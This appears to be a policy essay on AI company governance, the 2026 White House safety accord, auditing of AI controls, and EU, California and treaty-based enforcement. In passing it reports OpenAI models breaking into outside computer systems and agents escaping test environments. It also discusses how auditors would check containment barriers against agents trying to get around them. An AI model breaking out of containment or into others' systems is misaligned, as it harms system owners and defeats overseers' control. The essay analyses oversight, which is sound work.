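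| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Four of its five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs the trust. The other three trustees are a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

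The founders hold a single Class F share that lets them fill the remaining board seats. They keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other shares, but it lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

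Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors therefore have an unusual legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 Anthropic shares, so a charity could afford enough shares to sue. But courts accept an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have made it. The duty therefore mostly protects directors who choose safety over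 profit, and does little to make other directors do the same.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

Outside investors have little chance of overruling the Trust by themselves, but the founders are in a stronger position. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Before the share offering, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, did not find this mechanism in the company's charter. It is presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

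The structure therefore protects Anthropic's mission from investors much better than from the company's leaders. That makes sense if the founders will always be the people most committed to safety, but it's less reassuring if they might become too eager to stay ahead of their rivals.

As far as outsiders know, the trustees have never blocked anything the founders wanted, so nobody has seen how a serious dispute would end. One episode suggests that the Trust has not guarded its power very carefully. A director it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. The vacancy left the Trust without its majority. It had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

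A company can also change its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more capable models until it had adequate safety measures ready, arguing that a unilateral pause would not help if less careful rivals continued. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's argument has some force, but it means the company's governance can't be relied on for the most demanding kind of restraint, which is slowing down while rivals continue.

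Investors without votes can still exert pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times what it raised in November. It will probably need more money from investors, lenders or suppliers, and some of these are the same companies. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and offers to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion. In *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), The Irish Times expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. A long delay to a new model would test that patience regardless of who elects the board.

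### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

Delaware's attorney general agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation. When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation as a charity, so enforcement does not depend on a shareholder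 being willing to sue.

The main weakness in the OpenAI Foundation's oversight of the company is that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board after the reorganisation. Directors who approve a release in one role are unlikely to overrule themselves in the other. The exception was the chair of the safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one more Foundation director would not sit on the company's board.

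OpenAI's earlier structure was tested much more dramatically than Anthropic's. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this. Within days, Microsoft had offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to leave, and investors were pressing for Altman's return. He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

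A board's legal power has little effect if the staff can take their knowledge to a rival. But the directors had badly explained a decision that was not clearly about safety. Employees might have accepted a short delay to a model that an outside auditor had just called dangerous.

A second test came in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into outside computer systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. A committee that can stop a release needs to hear such warnings directly from staff, because executives who dismiss a warning have little reason to pass it on.

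OpenAI has not sold shares to the public. Altman said in September that it would delay doing so until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company therefore avoids stock-market scrutiny for now, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

### The White House accord

The break-ins also put pressure on the US government. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

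Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
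2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

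The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

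### Can the companies police one another?

Trump's main argument for the accord was that the companies would police one another because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the accord set expectations for oversight and transparency (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei, who has called for slower development, signed the accord but described it as only "a start".

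Critics doubted that self-policing would be enough. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist who expects hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the risks. CP24 also reports that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

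The critics have the better case on enforcement. Unlike the members of the nuclear operators' institute, the companies do not inspect one another, and no regulator enforces the accord.

The accord could still gain some legal force through ordinary company law. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a risk that is central to the business, or who knowingly ignore warnings about it. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. The board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety.

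An auditor's warning to a board committee about an AI model creates a written record of what the committee knew. If the directors did nothing and the model then caused expensive damage, shareholders would have a much stronger case against them. But such lawsuits are difficult to win, come after the harm, and compensate the company rather than the people the model injured.

### What would an auditor have to examine?

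The accord does not define who can audit, what independence means or how much the auditor must examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound.

Suppose a company has a rule that AI agents under test must not be able to reach the internet. An auditor who only reads the rule learns very little. A proper audit would have to answer several further questions:

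- **Design:** Would the barrier stop a capable agent that was trying to get around it? Somebody has to attack it to find out.
- **Operation:** Was the barrier in place during every test, including those run in a hurry before a release?
- **Detection:** If an agent got out, would an alarm reach a person with the authority to stop the test?
- **Repair:** After earlier failures, did the company fix the cause or only the particular fault?

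Random checks can help with the second question. If the barrier was missing in 1% of tests, an auditor who examined 60 tests at random would have a 45% chance of finding at least one failure. Examining 300 would raise the chance to about 95%. The auditor would also need a complete list of tests to choose from. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because a country's declaration may be incomplete.

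Auditing an AI company requires much more access than the public has. The auditor would need test records, private interviews with staff, and access to models that the company uses internally but has not released. To measure what a model can do, testers may also need a version without its usual safeguards, since a criminal might remove them. Companies will worry about leaks, so auditors would have to work on the companies' own computers and accept strict confidentiality. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, according to Mowshowitz.

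Timing is another difficulty. A financial auditor can review a year's accounts after the year has ended, but an AI company may release several models during that year. Desai mentions a new certification scheme for AI agents that includes technical tests every three months. Audits meant to prevent accidents would also have to cover major new models before release.

Even a thorough audit of this kind would only show that the company's controls work as intended, and those controls might be aimed at the wrong dangers. Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report as a general endorsement even when its scope is narrow, so each report should list what the auditor did not examine.

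### Who should pay the auditor?

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and its history shows the risk. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both payments at risk. Andersen approved misleading accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001.

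Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and it put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and supervising the auditor. It also created a public body to inspect the auditors, paid for mainly by a levy on listed companies. These reforms helped but did not solve the problem. In 2023 the inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they had picked many of those audits because they were riskier.

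An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides more direct evidence about payment. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned each auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

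AI companies could copy this system. The signatories could pay into a common fund. The White House task force, or the standards authority that three signatories are planning, could assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their work. But a pollution reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model, and few people are qualified to make that judgement. Many of them used to work for the companies and may still own shares in them. At the least, an auditor should not have helped design the controls under review, and should report to the board committee instead of to the executives.

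Anthropic already has a suitable committee. KSL reports that its safety and risk committee consists of two outside directors: Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee that nominates directors.

### What the law can compel

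Unlike voluntary commitments, legal duties bind any company that wants to do business where they apply. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. The strictest duties apply mainly to models above the Act's compute threshold.

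The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that annual rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, less than 2% of what the company kept from its share sale in November. A company competing for the lead might treat such a fine as a cost of doing business, but losing European customers would hurt it much more.

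The escapes from test environments will show how far these powers reach. European officials have been asking Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when an experimental agent is most likely to break out. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company later sold the same model in Europe, because the company would then have a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks.

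Some American law is starting to make safety commitments enforceable. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The fine is trivial for a company of this size, but the law lets a state official enforce a promise that only the company could enforce before. The company can still weaken the framework, though it must publish and explain the change.

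Some developers want federal law too. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws. A single federal law would spare companies from following many different state rules. It would also bind competitors, so a careful company would no longer lose business by spending more on safety. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the accord's four steps would be an obvious starting point for a bill.

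### Company duties inside a treaty

Under an AI treaty, each state would have to make its own companies comply, and the simplest way would be licensing. A government could require a licence to run a large cluster of AI chips, with conditions that matched the treaty. The operator might have to keep a list of its chips, a log of every large training run and hashes of the data needed to check that log. Norway and Finland's proposals for testing before release and access for evaluators could also become conditions of a licence.

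The accord's four layers would fit into such a system quite well. A company's internal team would prepare the records for the national declaration, and its auditor would test them. An executive could be required to sign them and face prosecution for lying. International inspectors could then recheck a sample of the auditor's work and focus on discrepancies. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on plant operators' accounts. The treaty would need to give inspectors the right to see the original records, because an auditor's summary could leave out whatever the company or its government wanted to hide.

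AI companies could help before a treaty exists, as chemical companies did by opening their plants for trial inspections. For example, an AI company could let an international team check its chip counts and training logs at one data centre.

These measures would not reveal a secret government project. An auditor sees only the company that hired it, and a state could cheat by building its own data centre or ordering the company to keep two sets of records. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared sites.

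Company governance also cannot give a rival state the assurance it wants. Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its directors, and OpenAI's Foundation can halt OpenAI's models, but neither has any power over Google or xAI. If every American company stopped work voluntarily, Chinese officials would have to trust that no board would change its mind and that the US government would not continue the work itself. American officials would have even less reason to rely on a Chinese company's promise, because the Chinese government could overrule it. Only the two governments can bind all the developers on their territory, admit foreign inspectors and answer to each other if a developer breaks the rules.
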